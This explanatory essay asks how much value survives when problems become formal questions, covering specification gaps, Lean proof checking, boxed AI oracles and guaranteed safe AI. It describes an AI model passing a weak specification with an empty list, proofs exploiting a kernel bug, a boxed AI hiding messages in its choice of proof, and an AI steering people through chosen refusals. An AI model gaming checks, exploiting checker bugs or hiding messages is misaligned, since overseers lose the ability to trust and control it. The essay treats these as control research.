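# How much real-world value survives when problems are turned into formally specified questions

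## What a closed formal question is

A closed formal question is one whose text and stated rules settle which answers are correct, without any further facts about the world. For example, "Which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to 8,051?" is closed, because anyone can check the answer 83 and 97 by multiplying. "How should the city reduce traffic?" is open. Two people can agree on the meaning of every word and still disagree about whether a new tram line is a good answer, and they may have to wait ten years to find out.

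Mathematicians and programmers have long worked with closed questions. These questions also matter in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm. Researchers there use the word "oracle" for an AI system that only answers questions. A wrong or manipulative answer can do damage when people act on it, even though an oracle looks safer than an AI system that runs a power grid. If the oracle receives only formal questions, an ordinary program can test each answer, and people can use the answers that pass without trusting the oracle. This restriction makes the oracle less useful, because most of what people would want to ask a very capable machine does not come in this form. Some researchers would accept that loss and confine strong AI to formal questions; others hope to avoid it by writing a world model, a formal description of the relevant part of reality,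 into the question. Both approaches depend on how much of a real problem's value remains after someone restates it formally.

To pose a problem formally, someone has to supply a set of possible answers (such as pairs of whole numbers, routes or programs), a rule that accepts or rejects each one, and the assumptions the rule relies on. The specification is the exact written statement of what an answer must satisfy. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI systems that write programs together with proofs of their correctness, defines a specification as a representation of the programmer's intent in a formal language. A specification can differ from what the people who wanted it intended, and this difference is the specification gap.

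### Sorting a list

Suppose someone wants a program that puts a list of numbers into ascending order. The possible answers are all programs that take in a list a₁, …, aₙ and give back a list b₁, …, bₘ. A natural first try at the rule is that, for every input,

b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₘ.

A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list satisfies this, since an empty list has no two items out of order. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a real case at MIT Lincoln Labs, where researchers tried GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, on a buggy sorting program. Their tests measured only whether the output was in order, and GenProg "repaired" the program by making it return an empty list every time. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on programming with AI, recommends replacing hand-picked test cases with a general property that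 a tool checks on thousands of random lists. Its sample property for sorting also covers only order, so a program that always returns an empty list would pass every check. The test case it replaces, which compares the output for 1, 3, 2 with 1, 2, 3, would have caught the fault.

The fix is to require that each value occur as many times in the output as in the input. This rules out the empty list, as well as a cheat from the lecture slides *Another classic mis-specification*, in which the program overwrites the list with the numbers 1 to n. Checking only order and length would not be enough. In a textbook exercise in *Specifications for a Sorting Program*, a program receives 7, 7, 2, 3, 6 and returns 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, where a 5 has replaced one of the 7s.

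A small error in a specification can allow a program that just returns the empty list. One specification tested by Bursuc and colleagues was meant to describe a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. It required that a value be in the output exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the output. An AI model returned the empty list, with a proof, and the checking software accepted it. A value that is missing from the output does not occur there once, so both halves of the condition are false and the condition holds, whatever the input contained. The specification should have separately required that the input and output have the same values and that no value occur twice in the output. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand, they judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poor translations of their originals. The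 tasks were small, familiar problems, most of which need fewer than 100 lines of code.

For a list of plain numbers, requiring order and "exactly the same items" leaves only one correct output, but it doesn't limit the running time. A program could try every arrangement of the list until it finds one in order. For 20 different numbers there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, which would take up to 77 years to try at a billion a second. So the specification needs a time limit, for example at most 100 × (n + 1)² elementary steps for a list of n numbers. That allows 44,100 steps for 20 numbers, which is plenty for any sensible method, and it also excludes programs that never stop. It helps to count steps rather than seconds because the number of steps follows from the program's text. The number of seconds depends on the machine and what else it is doing, so a limit in seconds would make the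 question depend on the world again.

The specification in the textbook exercise still leaves much out. If the items are entries in a phone book, two people may have the same name, and the specification allows them in either order. Anyone who wants them to stay in their original order has to add a clause. *What is a sorting function* quotes a standard textbook's definition, which covers only numbers, and raises the question of strings, sets and trees, some of which have no obvious order. In *Djinnlang* (2026), a programming language in which people write specifications and an AI model writes the code, the model has to prove that "less than or equal to" ranks any two items of the given type before it can show that sorting has a single result. This requirement makes a hidden assumption explicit. The specification also does not forbid the program from sending a copy of the list to a stranger,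 and no added clause would reveal that the user should have sorted by date.

### Checkers and what they rest on

A checker is a program that accepts or rejects a proposed answer by fixed rules. A few lines of code can check whether a sorting program sorted one list correctly. Checking that it sorts *every* list is harder. There are infinitely many lists, so testing can't cover them all, and the answer has to include a proof.

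People write these proofs in a proof assistant, software that lets them express statements and proofs in a formal language and checks each step. Lean is the most popular among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). A small part of the software, the kernel, does the checking. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that the rest of a proof assistant can be large, sophisticated and faulty without harm, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof the other parts produce.

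The kernel checks whether a proof establishes a statement, but it cannot check whether the statement is the one its writer intended. A post on the mathematicians' blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would be noticed, since the kernel should reject any attempted proof of a false statement. A statement that is accidentally too weak is worse, because its proof passes and the mistake can go unnoticed. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project that uses AI and Lean to design hardware, in which the human reads no proofs and asks only whether the proof checked and whether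 the statement is the intended one.

A guarantee's trusted base is everything it relies on without proof. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), an algebra paper with a Lean proof, describes its trusted base in unusual detail. The reader must trust Lean's kernel, the axioms (including two results from earlier literature that the paper adopts without formal proof), the software that runs 25 calculations outside the kernel, and the formal statement of the theorem with its four short definitions. The reader does not have to trust the paper's Python programs or the data they produce, because Lean checks the data. It also does not matter who or what wrote the Lean code. The appeal for an oracle is that the AI system's honesty is therefore not part of the trusted base.

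Checking a proof still relies on the kernel, and kernels have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted the proof even though it was invalid. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in the forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited an error in how the kernel handled one kind of definition, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after a colleague reported the bug. According to the release note from Lean (2026), the error allowed a malicious program to get a proof of any theorem past the kernel. An independent checker called nanoda did not share the error, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. An honest mathematician is unlikely to write such a proof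 by accident, but an AI system that searches for anything the checker will accept might well find one, so the quality of the checker matters more for oracles than it did for people.

### Why checking can be far easier than finding

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers, takes one line to state in Lean, given the definitions in Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib. Mathematicians had looked for a proof for 167 years when Levent Alpöge released one that is 17 million lines long on November 20, 2026. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the exported proof fills 61.6 gigabytes. One independent checker went through it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds using 64 threads, and another, nanoda, took just under 28 minutes using 80.

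Checking a formal proof takes less work than finding one because the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier steps by one of a small number of rules. It takes the steps one at a time, so its work grows roughly with the length of the proof. Whoever is looking for the proof has to choose the steps. If there are ten plausible moves at each of 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, while confirming the right one takes 50 checks. Clever methods shrink the search enormously, but most computer scientists believe that for many kinds of question, no method can find answers nearly as fast as a checker can confirm them.

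Because checking takes little effort, people can also check the same answer many times, which is the practical remedy for bugs like the one in July. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof within a day on four grounds. Experts had vetted the statement in Mathlib; dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file; two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement; and several checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The checks ran on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

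Checking an answer can be easier than finding it and still take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked the mathematician behind Xena to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile the code. The difficulty of checking also depends on how the question is worded. A program can check that a delivery route is under 500 kilometres by adding up the distances, but to check that it is the shortest route, the program has to rule out every other one. Unless the answer comes with a proof, that can be as hard as finding the route.

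### Three grades of closure

A theorem is closed by definition. Every term in it has a formal meaning, and no later discovery about the world can overturn a correct proof.

Other questions are closed only once someone has measured the answer. For example, a protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and one can ask where each atom ends up, given the chain's sequence. Researchers can fix the form of the answer (a set of coordinates) and the scoring rule (say, the average distance between predicted and measured positions) in advance, but the measured positions have to come from a laboratory. A program can compute the score only after those measurements are available. The answer key then includes any measurement errors, and it describes the protein in the laboratory, which may differ from the same protein in a living cell.

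The question of what a tax will do is closed only inside a model. Suppose a government wants to know which tax per litre on soft drinks would raise the most money. An economist assumes that people buy 100 million litres a year without the tax, and 20 million fewer for each dollar of tax. A tax of t dollars then raises t × (100 − 20t) million dollars, which reaches its maximum of $125 million at t = 2.50. That answer can be proved within the model. But if buyers actually cut back by 40 million litres per dollar, a tax of $2.50 drives sales to zero and raises nothing, and the best tax would have been $1.25. The government can check the revenue in its accounts afterwards. The effect on people's health is harder to measure, because it is the difference between a year with the tax and the same year without it, and only one of the two can be observed.

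### Where value can be lost

Value can be lost at five steps between a problem and a result: choosing the question, stating the aim, modelling the world, trusting the checker, and using the answer. For example, a hospital might want fewer patients to die while they wait for surgery, and a manager might order a program to sort the waiting list by urgency.

The choice of question comes before any formal work. If the hospital is short of operating theatres, a perfectly sorted list will save few people, and no checker can detect this. The statement of the aim may then omit something the manager cared about, such as how to order patients with equal scores. The sorting rule above allows the program to put the newest arrivals first in each group every week, which could leave the same man at the bottom of his group for a year. Modelling can also lose value, because the urgency score is a proxy, a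 computable stand-in for the quantity that matters, which here is the risk of death. The score may rest on tests from two months ago. A pure theorem avoids this modelling loss, which is one reason mathematics suits formal questions best.

Having to trust the checker is probably the smallest worry for a sorting program, and engineers know best how to reduce this loss, by using smaller kernels and more of them. The specification does not cover how the answer is used. Staff may phone patients from the top of the list down and remove anyone who does not answer, but the patients too ill to reach the phone are the ones at the top.

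## The case that formal questions alone could be worth a great deal

The people who make this case start from the pessimistic assumption that someone will build an AI system far more capable than any human before anyone knows how to give it good goals. They ask what useful work people could still get out of it. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), gave an early answer in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010). He proposed running the system in isolation and releasing only output that passes an automatic test.

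The isolation relies on homomorphic encryption, a technique for running a program while it stays encrypted. What the program is doing stays hidden from the computer running it, and the output is encrypted too, so whoever holds the key decides what to read. Christiano first wanted the AI to design a safe successor, which a program would then test for safety. When readers objected that certifying an AI as safe is extremely hard, he agreed that it probably is, but added that the technique has other uses. If a problem has a unique answer that a program can verify, people can ask the AI for that answer and read it only if it passes the check.

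The word "unique" matters, because a correct answer can still do harm when the AI gets to choose among several. Christiano's follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), gives the example of a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a threat encoded in it. If a theorem has 2²⁰ valid proofs (about a million), the AI's choice among them can carry a 20-bit message, and a proof of 17 million lines could carry a far longer one. When a question has only one possible answer, the AI can only give that answer or fail.

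*Proofs, Not Prayers*, an essay on overseeing AI with formal proofs, describes a looser version. A boxed AI writes, for example, an iPhone calculator app and a proof that the app is reliable and has no vulnerabilities. Many different apps would satisfy any such specification, so the AI can still choose among them, which Christiano wanted to prevent.

### Letting out one bit

Christiano's follow-up removes that freedom by hiding the answer. People write a question, such as "Is there a proof of this theorem with at most a million characters?" The AI passes its proof to a checker inside the box, and only the checker's yes-or-no verdict comes out. The verdict always comes out after the same delay, ten minutes in Christiano's example, because the AI could otherwise send a message by answering early or late. As long as the checker has no bugs, the AI cannot fake a "yes".

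This works for any question where a "yes" has evidence that a program can check quickly. Computer scientists call this class of questions NP and the evidence a certificate. More precisely, a type of question is in NP if there is a checker V such that the answer to a question x is "yes" exactly when V(x, c) accepts for some certificate c. The length of c and the running time of V must both stay below some fixed power of the length of x. The limit of 100 × (n + 1)² steps for sorting a list was a bound of this kind.

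The certificate for "Is there a delivery route under 500 kilometres?" is the route itself. For "Is there a program of at most 10,000 characters that meets this specification?", it is the program plus a proof that it meets the specification, provided the question also limits the proof's length. So the method covers a good deal of design work as well as mathematics. But it can't establish that the answer is "no". If the AI doesn't return a certificate, there may be no solution, or the AI may have failed to find one or withheld it.

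### Proving that there is no solution

Fischer (2022), in *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, fills this gap with interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a much weaker checker. If the checker follows a fixed script, the exchange doesn't let it verify anything beyond NP. It can verify much more if it can ask random questions that the prover can't predict.

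A small example shows how. Suppose a rule requires that at least one of two bits, x and y, be 1. Three of the four combinations satisfy it, but the AI claims that all four do. The checker first turns the rule into arithmetic:

p(x, y) = x + y − xy

This equals 1 when the rule holds and 0 when it doesn't, so adding it up over the four combinations gives the number of solutions. The checker asks the AI for a formula g(x) for part of that sum, p(x, 0) + p(x, 1). The true formula is x + 1, which gives g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 2 = 3. To support its claimed total of 4, the AI has to send a different formula, such as 2x + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4.

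The checker now picks a random value, say x = 7, even though 7 is not a bit. It works out p(7, 0) + p(7, 1) = 7 + 1 = 8. The AI's formula gives 15, so the checker rejects the claim. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the checker picks from a million values, a false line passes this check at most one time in a million.

The checker could have tried all four combinations of two bits, but 100 bits have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Instead, the checker goes through the bits one at a time, replacing each with a random number, and computes p only once, at the end. The formulas may be curves rather than lines, but two different curves of this kind also meet at only a few points. If the AI's claim that the total is zero passes this check, the checker can be almost certain that no solution exists.

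Adi Shamir and others extended the method around 1990 to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory below some fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and also questions that alternate between "there is" and "for every". Questions about perfect play in many games have this form. For example, is there a move such that, for every reply, there is another move that wins? The checker adds the values for a bit's two settings for "there is" and multiplies them for "for every", with extra steps that keep the formulas short.

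In Fischer's design the whole exchange happens inside the box, and again only the verdict comes out. People could then learn that a delivery route is the shortest possible, which a list of its stops doesn't show. But the theorem describes what a checker could verify, and no AI will be able to solve every problem in PSPACE. Fischer also did not know how much extra work the protocol would require of the AI, and the method may be useless in practice if that amount is very large.

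### Recovering a whole answer

Yes-or-no questions can be useful even to someone who wants a design. Christiano points out in his follow-up that people can recover the full answer by asking about it one bit at a time.

Take the question of which number from 2 to 15 divides 143. In four-bit binary, the candidates run from 0010 to 1111. Two are correct, 11 (1011) and 13 (1101), so an AI that gave a factor directly could choose which one to give, a choice the questions below don't allow.

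| Question | Numbers covered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there any such factor? | 2 to 15 | yes |
| Is there one that starts with 0? | 2 to 7 | no |
| Is there one that starts with 10? | 8 to 11 | yes |
| Is there one that starts with 100? | 8 and 9 | no |
| Is 1010 one? | 10 | no |

The only remaining possibility that starts with "10" is 1011, which is 11 in binary. The questions always lead to the smallest factor, so the AI can't choose which factor to give.

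This depends on being able to trust each "no". Suppose the AI had stayed silent at the third question and people had taken that as a "no". They would have moved on to numbers that start with 11 and ended up with 13. Being steered to a different factor of 143 is harmless, but being steered to a different machine design might not be. Christiano hoped to prevent this by rewarding the AI for solutions and destroying it for silence. He later added a note that the scheme doesn't work, after readers argued that an AI might accept its own destruction to help later AIs. Fischer's version requires the AI to prove each "no", so silence stops the process instead of redirecting it to another answer. The AI can still refuse to answer, and Fischer worries that well-chosen refusals could steer people towards the questions it wants them to ask.

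The number of questions need not be large. The simple method takes about two questions per bit of the answer, one for finding its length and one for reading it out. Christiano describes a faster method that needs about 80 questions for a proof of length one trillion. Finding the length takes about 40, because halving a trillion 40 times leaves about one. It takes about 40 more to find how many random extra conditions would rule out all proofs but one. The AI can then safely hand over that proof whole.

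### What people hope to buy with it

Proponents have listed many uses, some much closer than others to a question the checker could accept. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* (azsantosk, 2022) describes what a theorem-proving AI might earn and how to spend the money. Zoellner (2023) lists 20 uses in *A list of things I might do with a proof oracle*. Fischer gives a shorter list, with a verdict on each use.

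Some uses are already formal, or nearly so. Zoellner's list includes the Collatz conjecture. Fischer and azsantosk both mention codebreaking, which is formal because some widely used encryption can be broken by factoring numbers with hundreds of digits. The search for security holes is formal too, since a program's text is a formal object and one can ask for an input that makes the program do something forbidden. Fischer adds software and hardware built to a specification, and thinks everything in this group is pretty clearly possible. Zoellner's proposal for a new encryption scheme that resists quantum computers comes close, because cryptographers have formal definitions of security. A reader pointed out that such a scheme would not protect a message if an AI could get it from the memory of the person who received it.

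Other uses become formal once someone supplies data. Zoellner suggests asking for the trading program that would have made the most money on past prices. This question is fully specified, because a checker can run any candidate on the records, but the best-scoring program could be a list of the days on which each share rose, which would be useless for future trading. Christiano has a better example, a physical theory that accounts for a large body of unexplained measurements. If the question also requires the theory to be much shorter than the data, a program that merely stores the measurements fails. Formal questions could then cover part of science, although the next experiment could still contradict the theory.

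The uses with the largest promised effects are mostly the furthest from being formally stated. Zoellner would call an AI aligned if a simulation of all living humans, with unlimited time to study the world the AI created, would approve, but nobody can write down that simulation. He also wants a provably "helpful, harmless and honest" chatbot, and the social structure that best keeps large organizations from working against their own purposes. Azsantosk names nuclear energy, theoretical chemistry, materials science and mechanism design (the design of rules for auctions and markets), but doesn't state a question in any of them. Fischer thinks an oracle might design molecular machines, because physics and chemistry follow mathematical laws, but says he is not qualified to judge how hard such machines would be to specify.

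Zoellner's list also assumes away part of the difficulty, because his imagined oracle accepts problems stated about as precisely as those in a mathematics olympiad and formalizes them itself. Several readers objected that they could not see how to formalize most of the items. Zoellner replied that he had only meant to refute the claim that theorem provers would not help at all, and estimated that two or three of the 20 would be practical with systems built before the "singularity", the point at which AI progress runs away from human control. One reader thought only the chatbot was plausible, while Zoellner would have guessed that the Collatz conjecture was the easiest to formalize.

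Two or three formal questions could still be worth a lot of money. Azsantosk's plan is to earn $100 billion or more and spend it on an international organization that watches for dangerous AI research. By the post's figures, the US National Security Agency costs about $10 billion a year and the CIA about $15 billion, so that much could fund a comparable organization for several years. A reader replied that earning the money and funding the organization were separate plans, and that plenty of clever people already look for ways to make money. Azsantosk agreed that the plans were separate. Azsantosk explains the lack of concrete ideas by saying that finding them takes deep knowledge of both mathematics and another field, and brings no reward until the machine exists. That explanation was reasonable in 2022 but is weaker now that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis.

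*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* (2024) urged safety researchers to prepare for a time when proofs would be easy to find and the hard part would be posing good questions. Companies, including the start-ups Harmonic and Axiom Math, have moved into AI for mathematics, but in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) the mathematician Jeremy Avigad attributes much of their interest to the hope that mathematics will lead to general intelligence. So their investment is poor evidence that formal answers are valuable by themselves.

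### How high to set the bar

Most of these authors were looking for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI, which is a much higher standard than being worth a great deal. Fischer says that proofs, verified designs and code-breaking would be extremely impressive and would bring capital and power, but doubts that they would be pivotal. A speaker in Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue about AI safety, applies the same standard, granting that a one-bit theorem prover might be safe but calling it useless. Someone who wants better software or faster science can accept Fischer's assessment and still want a system that answers formal questions.

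Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks alignment is extremely difficult, conditionally supported this approach even by the higher standard. In *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), a written discussion, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that if proving theorems were enough to save the world, it would immediately become the obvious line of research. He said he "would pivot there" if one machine-readable proof would save the world, and imagined aliens who promise to hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for such a proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem about whole numbers. He thought there would then be a plausible, though not certain, way to succeed, because a system might find the proof by combining a huge store of fairly shallow patterns with a very deep search, without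 ever learning to reason as generally as people do.

He did not know of such a theorem. Every task he could think of that would save the world seemed much more dangerous to hand to an AI, and so did the profitable tasks. His support therefore does not extend to azsantosk's plan, which relies on many profitable proofs instead of one decisive proof.

Fischer acknowledges the same gap in his own proposal, writing that the main obstacle is the lack of "a mathematical definition of the questions that we want to solve". He ends by calling for work on a provably safe checker for interactive proofs and on mathematical specifications of things like molecular machines. Checkers that have been proven correct already exist for ordinary formal proofs. Specifying a molecular machine would first require describing the matter it is made of and the surroundings it has to work in.

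## The case that the world can be written into the question

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to state in a formal language what a machine may do.

They propose a "provable contract", secure hardware that sits inside a machine and does not act until it has checked a proof. To have a drone fly a certain route, an AI system would have to send the route along with a proof that the route obeys the drone's rules. As with Christiano's checker, people wouldn't have to trust the AI, but this check would control what machines do instead of what people can read.

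A contract of this kind needs rules, software that follows them and a proof that it does. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought writing the software and finding the proof were the two hard steps, and they expected AI to take over both. They wanted humans to stay responsible for the rules, with help from AI. An AI-assisted proof can now run to 17 million lines, so finding proofs is much less of an obstacle, and more of the difficulty lies in the rules and in the description of the world they refer to.

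### The three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a general scheme. The paper calls an AI system "guaranteed safe" if the system has a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and the safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows, by a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

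A weight on a spring, which Omohundro has used as an example in online discussion, is simple enough to show all three. The world model is the equation

ma = −kx

where m is the mass, a the acceleration, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting position. Suppose there is a wall 20 cm from the resting position and the specification is that the weight never reaches it. The proof uses the energy, E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is the speed. The energy changes at the rate v(ma + kx), which is zero according to the world model, so E never changes. Since ½kx² can't be larger than E, the weight never gets further away than √(2E/k). If k is 200 newtons per metre and the energy is 1 joule, that distance is 10 cm. The proof covers all future time, and nobody has to simulate anything.

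The world model has to predict what follows from any output the AI might give, in enough detail to express the specification. It has to include every effect that bears on the specification, but it can leave out anything else, such as the colour of a spring. For some specifications, the model would have to include an enormous amount. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, where almost any fact about the user's life could matter.

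They also require a specification that a system can satisfy completely. "Keep the risk below one in a million" gives a solver a stopping point, while "make the risk as small as possible" would keep it searching for ever stranger ways to reduce the risk slightly further. Ideally, the public would decide how much risk is acceptable. For the verifier, they rank eleven levels of assurance, from none to a proof short enough for people to read. Only the top three count as strong guarantees. Ordinary testing is near the bottom, because testers may miss a failure that an adversary later finds.

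### Allowing for what nobody can predict

The equation for the spring leaves out the possibility that someone kicks the weight. One remedy is to include a set of possible events in the model and require the proof to hold for all of them, so nobody has to predict which will happen. If kicks can add at most 2 joules in total, at any time and in any direction, the energy never exceeds 3 joules and the weight never goes beyond about 17 cm. Such a model is called conservative, or an over-approximation, because it allows everything that could really happen and probably much more.

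Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a model that lists everything a person might do, since an accurate and understandable model of human behaviour may be impossible. The proof would then have to cover each case. This is plausible for a pedestrian near a self-driving car. Someone who can move at most 3 metres per second will be within 6 metres of where they started after two seconds, so the car can stay out of that circle. The car will drive slowly on a crowded street, but it will still make progress.

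It is much harder to see how this would work for an AI that talks to people. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a co-author of the 2024 paper, asked how anyone would over-approximate human psychology or specify that an AI must not exploit it. A model that allows every possible reaction to a message includes the recipient doing something terrible, so sending nothing may be the only provably safe option. The same reader asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used such AIs only for tasks they could formally verify.

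Probabilities offer another way to allow for uncertainty. Suppose engineers are 99% confident in a model that gives a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and put the remaining 1% on a model that gives one in a hundred. The combined chance is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000. Nearly all of it comes from the model they hardly believe. To get a better guarantee, they would have to rule that model out, and more proofs about the first one wouldn't help.

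Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for how likely a guarantee is to hold when the model behind it may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, the guarantee holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, that is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. A short guarantee that is regularly renewed is therefore easier to defend than a permanent one, and they suggest deploying systems for limited periods.

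The formula doesn't determine ε, so people have to estimate it from experience, and experience with ordinary use is a poor guide when an attacker is looking for the places where the model is wrong. This is also the paper's criticism of testing. A formal proof removes the problem inside the model, but the problem returns when someone has to estimate how often the model fails.

Partly for this reason, the paper recommends monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup if observations contradict the world model. The guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and monitoring checks whether it is. This answers a comment on the co-author's post, which objected that monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee.

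### A machine that makes DNA

A DNA synthesizer builds strands of DNA from a sequence of letters in a file. According to Omohundro, anyone can buy one for a few thousand dollars, with no controls on what it makes. Both papers propose to change this, but they promise quite different things.

Dalrymple and colleagues' 2024 paper mentions synthesizers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the easy early targets. This is a narrow promise, that a machine will never make a sequence on a given list. Tegmark and Omohundro make the broader promise that a machine will never make anything harmful. They write that synthesizers would not operate without a proof of safety, and that AI systems for biochemical design would produce only designs provably safe for humans. The 2024 paper also gives a probabilistic version, in which an AI verifies for any given sequence that the risk of harmful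 use stays below a set limit.

| Part | Never make a listed sequence | Never make anything harmful |
|---|---|---|
| World model | How the machine turns a file into DNA, and how someone might tamper with it | The same, plus what any possible product could do to people |
| Specification | No product contains a sequence on the list | The risk of harm from any product stays below a limit |
| Verifier | Checks a proof about the machine | Checks a proof about the machine and human biology |

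In the narrow version, checking the software is a closed formal question. Suppose the list contains GATTACA (real entries would be far longer). A program can search every DNA order for those seven letters, and a proof can establish that it never misses them. The hardware is harder to verify because the model has to cover the pumps, the valves and physical tampering. But people designed the machine and have its drawings, and they can redesign it to make the proof easier. The main loss is in the specification. The machine would accept GATTACC, which may do the same thing in a cell, so it can meet its specification perfectly and still make something dangerous.

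The broad version needs a model of disease. Andrew Dickson, who wrote one of the two critiques the co-author considers most substantive, argues that the only precise way to predict what a new virus does to a person is to simulate the virus and the person for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a cell of about two billion atoms. They chose a minimal cell instead of a human one, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

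Even a perfect simulator would need data on the body's initial state. Dickson notes that a Google project took years to map about one millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. They would infer those facts from observations and allow for the uncertainty. Dickson replies that collecting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of building a model, and that their paper offers no way to avoid this.

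In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) is even more pessimistic about the broad promise and says that fulfilling it would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". But he also says he quite likes formal verification, and he maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs against general properties.

Dickson is too quick to assume that a proof needs a full simulation. Omohundro brought up the spring to make this point, since conservation of energy limits how far it can ever move, and nobody has to calculate its path. But the proof works because the spring obeys one short equation with a quantity that never changes. Nobody has found anything similar that limits what an unknown virus does in a body.

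One commenter objected that Dickson was attacking a straw man, because the proposal was to check narrower questions, and quoted the passage about certain pathogens. That is a fair defence of the passage, but the broad promise also appears in both papers, and Dickson quotes it accurately. His argument defeats the broad promise for the foreseeable future, but not the narrow one.

Omohundro's own reply also narrows the claim. He agrees that AI can't yet tell which sequences are harmful, and proposes that a synthesizer should accept only orders digitally signed by a governing body. The machine would erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it. The formal question is then whether an order carries a valid signature. This could be very valuable, because it would stop people from making whatever they like on a machine in their garage. But a committee would still have to judge whether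 a sequence is dangerous, and the proof would not show whether it judged correctly.

Dickson adds that a buyer can't easily tell whether a physical machine matches the one the proof describes. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and finding out could mean taking it apart. Mathematicians who check a proof in Lean don't have this problem, because the theorem is not about a physical object.

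### From the lander's computer to the landing

Dickson argues more generally that proofs concern symbols, and the world is not made of symbols. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck on part of the lander's onboard computer system. The tool explores every state the design can reach, so it can rule out certain design errors for all permitted inputs. This check didn't establish that the lander would reach the ground safely, or even that a transistor would not fail on the way down.

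According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software and programming errors account for about 20% of the failure risk. If verification removed all those errors and nothing else changed, the failure rate would fall from 50% to about 40%. That would be a substantial gain for a Mars programme, though many missions would still fail.

Dickson also says that advocates mostly hope for proofs of a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe, another commenter, replied that the 2024 paper doesn't depend on such proofs, because the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. That is correct and makes the proposal more realistic, but it is less reassuring for DNA, where a limit of one in a million per order would still allow about one failure in a million orders.

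Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that a world model hasn't solved the safety problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing those beliefs down where others can challenge them. They also expect the model to be simpler than the AI, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, an essay by a supporter of the approach, similarly argues that a proof establishes that a program meets its specification, so people can concentrate on whether the specification matches the world.

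Turning a problem into a formal question helps when the result is easier to check. This is true of the narrow synthesizer, because a list and a set of drawings are easier to check than an AI system's intentions. The broad synthesizer instead requires checking the whole of human biology, which is harder than checking most of what it replaced.

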